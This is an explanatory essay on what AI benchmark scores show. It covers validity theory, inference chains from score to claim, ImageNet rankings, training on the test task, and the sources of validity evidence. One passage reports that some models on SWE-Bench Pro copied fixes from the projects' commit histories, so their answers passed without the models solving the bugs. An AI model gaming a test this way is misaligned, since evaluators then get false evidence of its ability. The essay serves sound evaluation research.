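# What a benchmark score does and does not show: matching claims to a test's validation history

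## Scores, claims and validity

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The practice took hold in the late 1980s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded language translation and object recognition projects that fell far short of their promises, and it needed a way to measure progress. As Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the agency set concrete problems, published data for working on them, and graded the resulting systems on data their builders had not seen. The use of benchmarks has since spread beyond funding decisions. The European Union's AI Act counts them among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, a use that Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Measurement to Meaning*.

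A benchmark score describes how one system performed on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. People usually want to know something broader. Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students. Its developer reports an accuracy of 75%. A reviewer writes that the model is good at competition mathematics. A journalist then writes in a headline that it reasons like a human expert.

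Salaudeen and colleagues, who use a version of this example, name each step. The 75% is a measurement, which assigns a value to a property of the system. The reviewer's sentence is an evaluation, which interprets the measurement in some context. The headline is a claim, an assertion about the system based on the evaluation. (Strictly, the reviewer has already made a modest claim, since "good at competition mathematics" goes beyond reporting the score.) The evaluation and the claim add no new data. The headline may well be true, but 15 out of 20 is not enough to show it.

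Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the classic benchmark as having four parts: a problem, a standard dataset, a scoring rule and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to name the digit in each image. The dataset is split into images for training models and images for testing them. The scoring rule is accuracy, the share of test images that a model names correctly, and a public leaderboard ranks the results. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so MNIST no longer separates good methods from very good ones.

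An instrument is any standard procedure that yields a score, such as a benchmark, a bar exam or a personality questionnaire. In the olympiad case, the instrument is the set of 20 problems and the rule for marking them. The test measures a configuration, which consists of the model version, its reasoning setting, its tools, its prompts and the software around it. A model that is allowed to run code and spend an hour on each problem is a different configuration from the same model answering immediately, so a score for one does not apply to the other.

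A claim's targeted property is what the claim is about, and it can be a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something that people can observe directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular linear algebra textbook. The claim "this model will do well on the textbook's exercises" therefore targets a criterion. A construct is an abstract property that people can only measure indirectly, such as honesty or mathematical reasoning, which is the target of the claim "this model reasons like an expert."

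Salaudeen and colleagues think the olympiad score gives reasonable support to the textbook claim because olympiad problems often call for undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. This reason is weak, since olympiad setters keep to problems that school mathematics can solve, and a contestant can win a gold medal without having studied eigenvalues. But this matters little, because anyone who doubts the claim can test the model on the textbook's problems.

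A claim about mathematical reasoning can't be settled that way, because researchers first have to decide what "reasoning" covers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, use "demeaning text" as an example. The everyday term has many meanings. A researcher can narrow it to a list of linguistic patterns, such as sentences that equate a social group with an animal or a disease, then train a classifier to spot those patterns, and only then label a system's outputs. Wallach and colleagues object that machine learning researchers tend to go straight to the classifier without first narrowing the term. The same step is easy to skip with "reasoning". Someone who takes it to mean the ability to find a proof will draw different conclusions from the same 15 problems than someone who also includes the ability to notice that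 a question is badly posed.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives roughly the same score. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation or use of a score. A test can be highly reliable even when no evidence or theory supports a particular interpretation or use of its scores.

Suppose the model saw all 20 olympiad problems, with their published solutions, during training. It scores 15, 15, 14, 15 and 16 in five runs, but when someone writes 20 new problems of the same difficulty, it solves only 6. The original score was reliable, since it barely changed between runs. It was good evidence that the model can answer those 20 problems, but almost no evidence that it can solve olympiad problems it has not seen. A hundred more runs would only have measured its performance on the original 20 problems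 more precisely.

A claim based on a score does depend on the score being consistent across runs. If the five runs had scored 15, 4, 11, 19 and 7, any single score would be weak support for any claim.

### How the idea of validity changed

Psychologists and educators worked on this problem for a century before language models existed. In the early decades, they treated validity as a fixed property of a test that they could express as a statistic. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* summarizes the question of that period as whether test scores correspond to other measures. Researchers usually answered it with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together.

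Correlating test scores with a criterion works well when the criterion is trustworthy. An employer with no interest in whether applicants can manipulate blocks may still find a block test useful if its scores predict something the employer cares about. But properties like anxiety and intelligence have no agreed outside measure to correlate with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), addresses this problem. The paper grew out of the work of an American Psychological Association committee that had distinguished four kinds of validation. Predictive validation compares a test with a later criterion, and concurrent validation compares it with a criterion measured at about the same time. Content validation shows that the items are a fair sample of some defined body of material. Construct validation is for properties that no criterion or body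 of material can adequately define.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation and a description of the experiment are enough to justify using X to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. This pattern fits anxiety but not ambition. They called the system of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observable behaviour its "nomological network", and held that a construct gets its meaning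 from its place in that network.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" also treats validity as a matter of degree. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as something independent of knowledge, and a test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then 36% is a lower bound on the share that does reflect creativity, though a tentative one, because the test and the task might also share something irrelevant. An estimate of between 36% and 84% is wide, but it is more honest than saying "the test is valid".

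"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) changed validity from a property of tests to a property of the inferences people draw from them, with the sentence "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." People may draw several inferences from a single test, and some can be valid while others are not.

Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, built a general theory on that idea in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). By then, textbooks listed content, criterion and construct validity as three separate types. Messick unified them by treating all three as evidence about what a score means. He applied the terms "valid" and "invalid" to that meaning, because scores depend on the people answering and the setting as well as the items. Researchers must therefore check whether the meaning holds for each new group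 or setting, so validation is never quite finished.

Messick named two ways a score can misrepresent the property a test is meant to measure. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out important parts of the property. For example, a test of twenty olympiad problems doesn't measure the ability to choose a question worth a year's work, which is a large part of what expert mathematicians do. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something unrelated to the property affects the scores. A reading test is too easy for a pupil who already knows the passage, as is a benchmark for a model that has memorised the solutions. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of validity, but some theorists prefer to separate the support for an interpretation of the scores from the case for acting on it.

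The unified theory lacked a procedure, which Kane supplied in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Kane's procedure is to write out, as an argument, the inferences and assumptions that lead from a test taker's responses to the conclusion, then check whether the argument is complete and its assumptions plausible. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this approach to machine learning benchmarks.

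The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the field's official statement, define validity as how well theory and evidence back up a particular reading of the scores for an intended use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends this definition as a consensus that joins interpretation to use after a century of disagreement. Three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists issue the Standards jointly. The current edition dates from 2014, and *History of the Standards* lists earlier ones from 1966, 1974, 1985 and 1999. In June 2024 AERA, the educational researchers' association, announced the members of the committee revising the Standards.

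### Does validity belong to the test or to the reading of its scores?

The consensus, shared by Messick, Kane and the Standards, is that validity belongs to an interpretation or use of scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject this in *The Concept of Validity* and argue that validity is a property of the test itself. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

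The interpretation view appeals largely because it fits how people use tests. A school may have good grounds for using a mathematics test to place pupils in next year's course but poor grounds for using it to judge their teachers, so whether the test is valid depends on what it is used for. The same goes for the olympiad problems. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning can still support narrower claims, and calling the whole benchmark invalid would discard those claims. The employer's block test is a harder case for the causal side, because it may predict job performance very well even though nobody knows what attribute it measures, or whether it measures a single attribute.

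The causal view starts from what most people mean by a valid test, which is one that measures what it is supposed to measure. A mercury thermometer measures temperature because heat expands the mercury. That would be true even if nobody had gathered evidence for it, and no amount of evidence could make a barometer measure temperature. Correlation is a poor substitute for this causal link, since two measures can rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the property being measured. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how an attribute produces a score, instead of cataloguing how the attribute relates to other attributes.

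Borsboom and others strengthened this criticism in *The end of construct validity* (2009) with the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things released. The chemists had what looked like good evidence for it. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measurements of phlogiston were valid until the theory collapsed and invalid afterwards, even though the measurements had not changed. Worse, the interpretation "this test measures nothing" could be highly valid if the evidence for it were strong.

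The first of these results is less of a problem for the interpretation view than the paper suggests. A defender of that view can say the phlogiston readings were well supported for their time, just as a jury can reach a well-supported verdict that later turns out to be false. This fits with Messick, who said openly that validity evolves. But the defender cannot keep using "valid" to mean that the instrument really measures its intended target, and needs a separate term for that.

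The causal view defines validity but gives people who have only scores and correlations no way to tell whether a test is valid. It also doesn't cover how a test is used. Under this definition, a test that measures arithmetic remains valid even when someone uses it to hire lifeguards. The requirement that the attribute exist is also demanding. Accuracy on a textbook's exercises clearly exists, but it is an open question whether "reasoning" is one attribute of a language model, several, or none. Until someone answers that question, we can't use the causal definition to determine whether a reasoning benchmark is valid.

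Each account of validity is weak where the other is strong, so several writers have proposed that the two address different questions. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) themselves separated what it means for a test to be valid from how to know that it is, how to investigate it, and when to use the scores. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, treats the two accounts as complementary, and Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Hood. On this view, the causal account concerns what is the case, while the interpretation account concerns what anyone has reason to believe. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) separates out a further question, whether the construct itself is legitimate, and the phlogiston measurements arguably failed on that question.

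The history of temperature, which Cronbach and Meehl tell for a different purpose, shows how the questions are related. People first judged heat by touch. Then they noticed that a column of mercury rose and fell with what they felt, that observers agreed more about the column than about the feeling, and that samples of one material always melted at nearly the same reading. An explanation of why heat expands mercury came later. Heat had caused the mercury to expand all along, but the grounds for trusting that link accumulated over generations. Thermometers eventually replaced touch as the way to judge heat, although their agreement with touch had been the first reason to trust them.

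This proposal is the most useful of the three positions for anyone reading a benchmark score, because some claims about AI systems assume more than others. "It solved 15 of these 20 problems, so it will probably do well on next year's" is a prediction. Evidence that past scores predicted later ones would support it, without any theory of how the model works. "It reasons like an expert" is a causal claim, even if the speaker doesn't realise it. It implies that expert-like reasoning produced the 15 correct answers, and that a model with less of it would have scored lower. But a model that had memorised the solutions could have produced the same 15 answers.

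## The inferences between a score and a claim

The step from 15 solved olympiad problems to expert-like reasoning depends on assumptions, such as that the model hadn't seen the solutions. Freiesleben and Zezulka turn Kane's procedure for checking such assumptions into a formula for benchmarks:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ is the measurement of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a list of assumptions, and $I$ is the inference someone wants to draw. The measurement and the assumptions together imply the inference. So a critic who accepts the measurement but doubts the inference has to doubt at least one assumption in $A$, and anyone who uses the measurement to argue for the inference has to defend all of them.

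The procedure has four steps. Researchers define the inference they want to draw, including its scope. They specify the conditions that would make it valid. They gather evidence for and against each condition. Then they limit the inference to what the evidence supports and repeat the steps with the narrower version.

Suppose a university wants an AI tutor for its first-year linear algebra course. It draws 200 exercises at random from a textbook publisher's large exercise bank, and a model solves 148 of them, or 74%. The university would like to infer that the model can tutor its students. For this inference to hold, the model has to do about as well on exercises outside the sample and on the problems students bring from lectures and old exams. Solving problems also has to be a large part of tutoring, and the good the tutor does has to outweigh the harm from its wrong answers. Suppose the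 university checks and finds that the model does about as well on old exams as on the exercise bank, but usually can't find the mistake in a student's working. It should then drop the claim about tutoring and claim only that the model solves about three quarters of problems like these. That might be enough to let the model draft answer keys for a lecturer to check.

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the parts of such an argument sub-inferences. The four that matter here are generalization, extrapolation, conceptualization and decision. (For a sociology contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, they add a fifth, about whether low scores reveal a limit on what anyone could predict.) Kane compared the steps to the spans of a bridge, which can't be crossed if one span fails. The university's weak step is the one that concerns the student's working, so testing the model on another thousand exercises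 would waste money.

The conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka list are sufficient, though weaker ones are sometimes enough. If a condition fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the score is no longer a reason to believe it.

### From the tested items to others like them

The university drew its 200 exercises to learn about the rest of the bank. This is a generalization inference, and it has the best-developed theory of the four because it is a problem in statistical estimation. What the university has is the empirical error, the average error on the items it tested:

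$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

In this formula $f$ is the model, $n$ is the number of exercises, $x_i$ is an exercise, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $\ell$ is the scoring rule, which here gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model got 52 of 200 wrong, so its empirical error is 0.26. What the university wants is the expected error, the average over the whole population of exercises $(X, Y)$ that the sample came from:

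$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

The first number can estimate the second if three conditions hold. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be drawn independently from a single population, and there must be enough of them.

The number of items needed depends on the desired precision. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent items correctly, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 74% on 200 items, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 68% to 80%. If the university repeated the draw many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on the bank. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes 800 items,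 and narrowing it to one percentage point on either side takes about 7,400.

The interval only accounts for chance in which exercises were drawn. It applies to new exercises from the same bank, not to proofs, exams or tutoring. It also assumes that the other two conditions hold, and the calculation gives the same result whether or not they do. Suppose the exercises come in 40 groups of five, each group about a single matrix, and the model tends to get a whole group right or a whole group wrong. The university then has closer to 40 independent results than 200, and the interval should be closer to 60% to 88%.

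Reusing a test causes a different problem. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a model on the same 200 exercises and reports the best result, the reported score will on average be almost six points too high, assuming the versions' chance errors are independent. (In practice the versions will tend to fail on the same hard exercises, so the inflation will be smaller.) Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this kind of dependence doesn't always ruin the estimate, but it can make the margin of error much wider.

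When two models attempt the same tasks, overlap between their intervals doesn't settle whether the difference in their scores is luck. *APEX Benchmarks*, the company Mercor's leaderboards for professional work, listed Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% ±4.7 and its Opus 5.5 at 73.5% ±4.9 on the same consulting, banking and legal tasks. The intervals overlap almost completely, which suggests that the order could be luck but isn't enough to establish it.

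To see why, suppose the university tests a second model that solves 140 of the 200 exercises, four percentage points below the first. If the first model solved everything the second did plus eight more, the gap is nearly three standard errors, which is strong evidence that the first is better on this bank. If the first solved 28 exercises that the second missed, and the second solved 20 that the first missed, the same gap is little more than one standard error. The totals are identical in both cases, so it helps when developers publish results for each item.

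Very small tests are nearly useless for ranking models that are even moderately close in accuracy. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examined the shortened benchmarks that researchers use to save time and money. Ten questions from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, could not reliably rank two models unless their accuracies on the full set differed by almost 15 points.

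### Other tests, the task itself and the decision

An extrapolation inference extends a result from one benchmark to others, for instance from this publisher's exercises to another's. It requires that performance stay similar across the relevant alternative problems and populations, and that scores under one scoring rule be informative about scores under other relevant rules. The second condition would not be met if the model's final answers were usually right but a lecturer who marked the working would fail it. Which alternatives are relevant depends on the claim. A few other books are enough for "it can do the exercises in books like this one", whereas the alternatives for "it can do linear algebra" include nearly every way that anyone might set a linear algebra problem.

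A conceptualization inference goes from benchmarks to the task they stand for. It requires that the problem capture the essential parts of the task, that the data represent the task's full range, and that the scoring rule reflect what it means to do the task well. Kane grouped this step with extrapolation. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate the two, partly because researchers can check an extrapolation by running more tests, while a conceptualization needs an argument about what the task is. If every exercise bank leaves out proofs, testing the model on ten more won't show that it can prove results in linear algebra.

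A decision inference adds a rule for acting on the score, such as "use the model if it scores above 70%". Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions from Kane. The rule must reflect the benefits and drawbacks of the action, it must be fair to the relevant groups, and it must not have worse side effects on the wider system than other rules would. In their example, energy companies use forecasts of wind and sunshine to decide how much backup power from fossil fuels to arrange, and benchmarks help people choose the forecasting model. The model with the lowest average error could be the wrong choice if its mistakes fall on calm, dark days, when the backup matters most.

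A decision based on a score can be wrong even when the interpretation of the score is right. The university may be correct that its model solves 74% of such exercises and still regret replacing its human tutors, perhaps because students stop asking for help.

Each of these steps brings in new conditions, so the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence has to be. Salaudeen and colleagues state this rule and apply it to the two claims about the olympiad model, that it will do well on a linear algebra textbook and that it has reached expert-level mathematical reasoning.

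The textbook claim is about a criterion, so it only requires evidence that olympiad scores predict textbook scores. A researcher could collect both scores for 30 models and see how closely they match. As with the employer's block test, the prediction could be accurate even if no one had a theory of what the problems measure.

The reasoning claim is about a construct, so researchers have to show that the score measures reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues ask for evidence that the test reflects the internal structure of reasoning, with its subskills fitting together as expected. The score should also agree with other measures of reasoning, such as expert judgments, and be distinguishable from measures of other things, such as memorization. These checks require what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI research doesn't have an explicit one.

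Their rule is right, but it doesn't include a way to measure the gap, and intuition is a poor guide to which gaps are wide. For example, models' accuracy fell by more than a tenth between ImageNet and a careful copy of it, although the gap between the two looks about as narrow as a gap can be.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a large database of photographs, each with a label for the object in it. Researchers built a contest on it in which models sorted images into 1,000 classes. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points, which helped start the deep learning boom. The lowest reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress in image classification as a whole. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the chain to examine that inference.

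The generalization step is weaker when models are not independent of the test, and researchers had developed models against the same ImageNet test images for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this mattered by testing those models on new images, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

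Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the old ones. The copying procedure also introduced a statistical bias, which accounts for much of the drop. Reuse of the old test images, an obvious explanation, fits the results poorly. If researchers had been fitting their models to those images, the effect should have built up over time and the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but the newer, more accurate models lost less.

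Sampling error can't explain the drop either. ImageNet's test set has roughly 100 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so the standard error of an accuracy score is a small fraction of a percentage point. The scores were precise estimates of accuracy on one population of images, but the new images came from a slightly different one.

At the extrapolation step, rankings carry over to new data much more reliably than absolute scores. Kornblith and colleagues (2019), as reported by Freiesleben and Zezulka, tested 16 ImageNet models on other image classification tasks and found that the order of the models hardly changed. Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt trained six well-known methods from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet in little except size. The methods that had brought gains on ImageNet brought similar gains on ImageNot. Accuracy was much lower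 on the new datasets, and other researchers found that even small corruptions of an image could reduce it sharply. Changing the scoring rule also left the rankings largely the same, although some models' leads shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per image.

ImageNet looks strangest at the conceptualization step. Each image has one official label, but about 20% of the images have several plausible ones. A photograph of a desk, for example, may also show a lamp and a keyboard. The contest therefore used the top-5 metric, which lets a model make five guesses and counts the answer as correct if the official label is among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka use a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, a small dog, to show how this metric can go wrong. A model gets full marks if it guesses "miniature schnauzer" along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but none if it guesses two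 other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even though all five would be reasonable guesses for a dog sitting on a street. The choice of classes was also odd, since the organisers added 90 dog breeds to make the contest harder.

Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the claim that a model's error rate on ImageNet is its error rate on image classification in general. They keep the more limited claim that models which rank higher on ImageNet also tend to rank higher on other image classification tests.

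The ranking claim still holds because it rests on a much weaker assumption. Let $g$ be the function that maps a model's accuracy on ImageNet to its accuracy on another set of images. Claims about absolute accuracy require $g$ to leave every accuracy roughly unchanged, while claims about rankings only require $g$ to be increasing, so that a higher accuracy on ImageNet always means a higher accuracy on the other set. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 69% on new images and another falls from 70% to 57%. The original scores were badly wrong as predictions of the new ones, but the order is the same and the lead has grown from 10 points to 12. Recht and colleagues also found that gains on the original images corresponded to larger gains on the new ones.

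Methods that did better on ImageNet usually did better elsewhere, which is enough to justify using it to track progress. But a model's rank doesn't show whether it is good enough to use. A hospital that wants software to sort skin photographs has to know how often the software will be wrong, and even the top-ranked model may be wrong too often.

### Do rankings hold up for language models?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, generalizes the ImageNet result to other benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on it for years. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase that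 also appears in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His view would explain why benchmarks worked despite this practice. If what matters is the order of the models, inflated scores do little harm as long as they are all inflated by similar amounts.

But Hardt doesn't think this stability carries over to language models as people usually test them. The ImageNet contest supplied the training images, so its rankings mostly reflected differences in method. Language models are trained on different and often secret text, so their rankings reflect differences in both method and data.

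Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models by combining each year's public training recipe with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. They estimate that better data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The training runs were small and scored on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, so the ratio may differ for large models.

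Some training data helps a model on a test because it resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating. A developer who adds many exam-style questions and answers to the training data breaks no rules, but the model is then better prepared for the test than its rivals.

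They measured the effect with 56 models, which ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and two benchmarks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge, and GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems. To compare old and new models fairly, they fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy and $C$ is the computing power used to train it. The constant $c_e$ is the point where accuracy begins to rise above $r$, the level of random guessing, and $\alpha$ is how fast it rises after that. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and $\epsilon$ is noise. So $\theta$ is how much more accurate the newer models are at equal computing power, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

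Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models' lead became small and was no longer statistically significant, and the order of the models on both benchmarks changed significantly.

Two further experiments make their explanation convincing. In the first, they gave the extra training to only some copies of the older models, and those copies gained a lead much like the one the newer models had. In the second, they took two benchmarks where newer models had no apparent advantage, ARC and HellaSwag, and rewrote the questions in the multiple-choice style of MMLU, after which the newer models did have an advantage. Practice with the format explains this much more easily than leaked answers do, because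 the underlying questions were the same in both versions.

Preparation of this kind can also weaken a model's other abilities. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for selecting training text that resembles particular benchmarks, with the test questions removed. Models trained this way matched ordinary ones with 35% to 55% of the computing power. When the text was selected to resemble the standard benchmarks, the models did best on those benchmarks but lost some of their broader abilities. So a model can rise in a ranking without having seen the test questions, yet get worse, relative to its rivals, at tasks the ranking leaves out.

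Equal preparation might bring back the stable rankings of the ImageNet years. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, once as released and once after training each model on the benchmark's practice data. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

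For the models as released, the average tau was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked roughly 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks on the same subject, with an average tau of 0.55 for mathematics. After equal preparation, the overall average rose to 0.76, which means opposite orders for about 12% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

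The extra training might create the agreement by making all the models more alike, but Zhang and colleagues found some evidence against this for base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Before any extra training, how well these models predicted fresh text from 2025 matched the later benchmark rankings well, with a tau of 0.78, so the agreement seems to reflect something already in them. For models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, tau was only 0.51.

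The purpose of the ranking also matters. Zhang and colleagues say their method compares the potential of models, which a company needs to know if it plans to train a model further on its own documents. Someone who will use a model without further training should care about how it performs now, and benefits if practice on last year's exam helps the model answer this year's questions.

The correction is mostly unavailable for the leading commercial models. Zhang and colleagues tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they note that some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models further. Many benchmarks also no longer come with practice data. Hardt's case for rankings therefore holds for image classifiers and, fairly well, for small language models with equal preparation. There is little direct evidence that it holds for the models at the top of today's leaderboards.

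Another weakness of rankings that combine many tasks is that they can change with the models and questions included. Hardt compares them to elections in which each task votes for an order of the models, and notes that adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order at the top. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports 100 simulations that assembled 1,000-question tests in four different ways. Changing the mix of questions sometimes preserved the overall order, but it could still reverse the order of two particular models or alter which model a buyer would pick.

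Some evidence points the other way. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) ranks nine training datasets using models of the same size, trained on equal amounts of text. The ranking is by average score on 11 tasks, and leaving out any single task barely changed it, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two averages in each comparison share ten of the 11 tasks and the figures don't account for sampling error. The models also differed in little except their data, whereas commercial models on a public leaderboard can differ in any respect.

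Scores can even differ in how the company ran the test. In September 2026, published results for coding agents put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubts that this was the real order, because companies publish so little about the prompts, tools and surrounding software behind such numbers. Such a ranking compares whole configurations, so a lead that readers credit to the model could come from better tools.

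A buyer with a particular job in mind may do better to skip the general leaderboard. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) generated new tests for four specialised domains and found that three different models took first place across the four. The models themselves wrote the questions and graded the answers without any human check, so the result calls for some caution. Still, a firm that wants help with tax law would probably learn more from 200 tax questions of its own than from a general ranking, though a four-point lead on 200 questions may be luck.

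## What a validation history contains and when it expires

A benchmark's validation history is all the evidence about the test, with a date on each piece. A well-known benchmark usually has evidence such as audits of its answer key, comparisons with other tests, and reports that its questions have leaked. A firm that writes 200 tax questions of its own starts with no evidence about its test except the questions themselves.

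Each entry should give the finding, the test version, the models tested, the test conditions, and how people used the scores. For the university's linear algebra test, an entry might read: "March 2025. First edition of the exercise bank, 12 models, no tools. Accuracy was within four points of accuracy on old exams. Used to choose a model for drafting answer keys." This entry doesn't cover models that can run code, so if the university later considers one, someone has to repeat the comparison with the old exams. A new use for the scores would also need its own entry.

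People often call a benchmark "validated" without any of these details, which is like calling a patient "tested" without naming the disease.

### Five sources of evidence

The Standards list five sources of validity evidence: the test's content, test-takers' response processes, the test's internal structure, the relations between its scores and other variables, and the consequences of using it. A claim needs evidence only for its assumptions, so not every claim needs all five.

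Evidence about a test's content comes mainly from experts who compare its items with what it is supposed to cover. In *Evidence for Test Validation*, Sireci and Benítez (2023) describe an adult reading test whose items were rated by reading teachers from 1 to 6 for how well each measured its objective. About 73% of the items had a median rating of 4 or more, and the rest needed revision or removal. Benchmark builders often borrow material written for another purpose. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is poor evidence of how it handles large numbers. Content evidence supports claims about which tasks a score covers, and it can show that a claim is too broad before anyone runs a model.

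Response processes are the ways test takers arrive at their answers. Sireci and Benítez describe a case in which Spanish and Dutch people rated how important family was to them. Interviews showed that the Spanish were thinking of their extended family and the Dutch only of their nuclear family, because *familia* and *gezin* differ in meaning. Researchers therefore couldn't compare the two sets of ratings.

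With AI models, this kind of evidence can show that a correct answer doesn't mean what it appears to mean. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark in which models fix bugs and add features in real software projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. The copied code worked, but a model can't fix a new bug this way because the history doesn't yet contain the solution. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) defines response-process evidence for language models as evidence that the mechanisms producing their outputs match the ones an interpretation assumes. Any claim about how a model succeeded, such as "it reasoned its way to the answer", needs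 this kind of evidence.

Internal structure is the pattern of relations among the items. A single total makes most sense when the items behave like measures of one thing. Suppose half of the 20 olympiad problems are geometry and half are combinatorics, and models that are good at one tend to be bad at the other. Two models could then both score 10, one mostly on geometry and the other mostly on combinatorics. Researchers look for such patterns with factor analysis, which finds the smallest number of dimensions that can account for how the item results vary together. In one study that Sireci and Benítez cite, researchers expected a test of "computational thinking" to measure several dimensions but found evidence of only one, algorithmic thinking. Evidence like this supports the claim that one number summarises one ability, but it doesn't settle which ability.

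The fourth source is how the scores relate to other variables. Sireci and Benítez report on 178 students who took both the adult tests and a high-school equivalency exam. The two reading scores correlated .73 and the two mathematics scores .67, while reading and mathematics scores correlated only .45 to .50. High correlations between measures of the same property are convergent evidence, and lower ones between measures of different properties are discriminant evidence. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), benchmarks need both before we can trust that they measure a general capability. The rankings that Zhang and colleagues collected for models as released would do badly on this check, because mathematics benchmarks agreed with each other hardly more than benchmarks did on average. A claim about a criterion, such as accuracy on old exams,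 does not need discriminant evidence.

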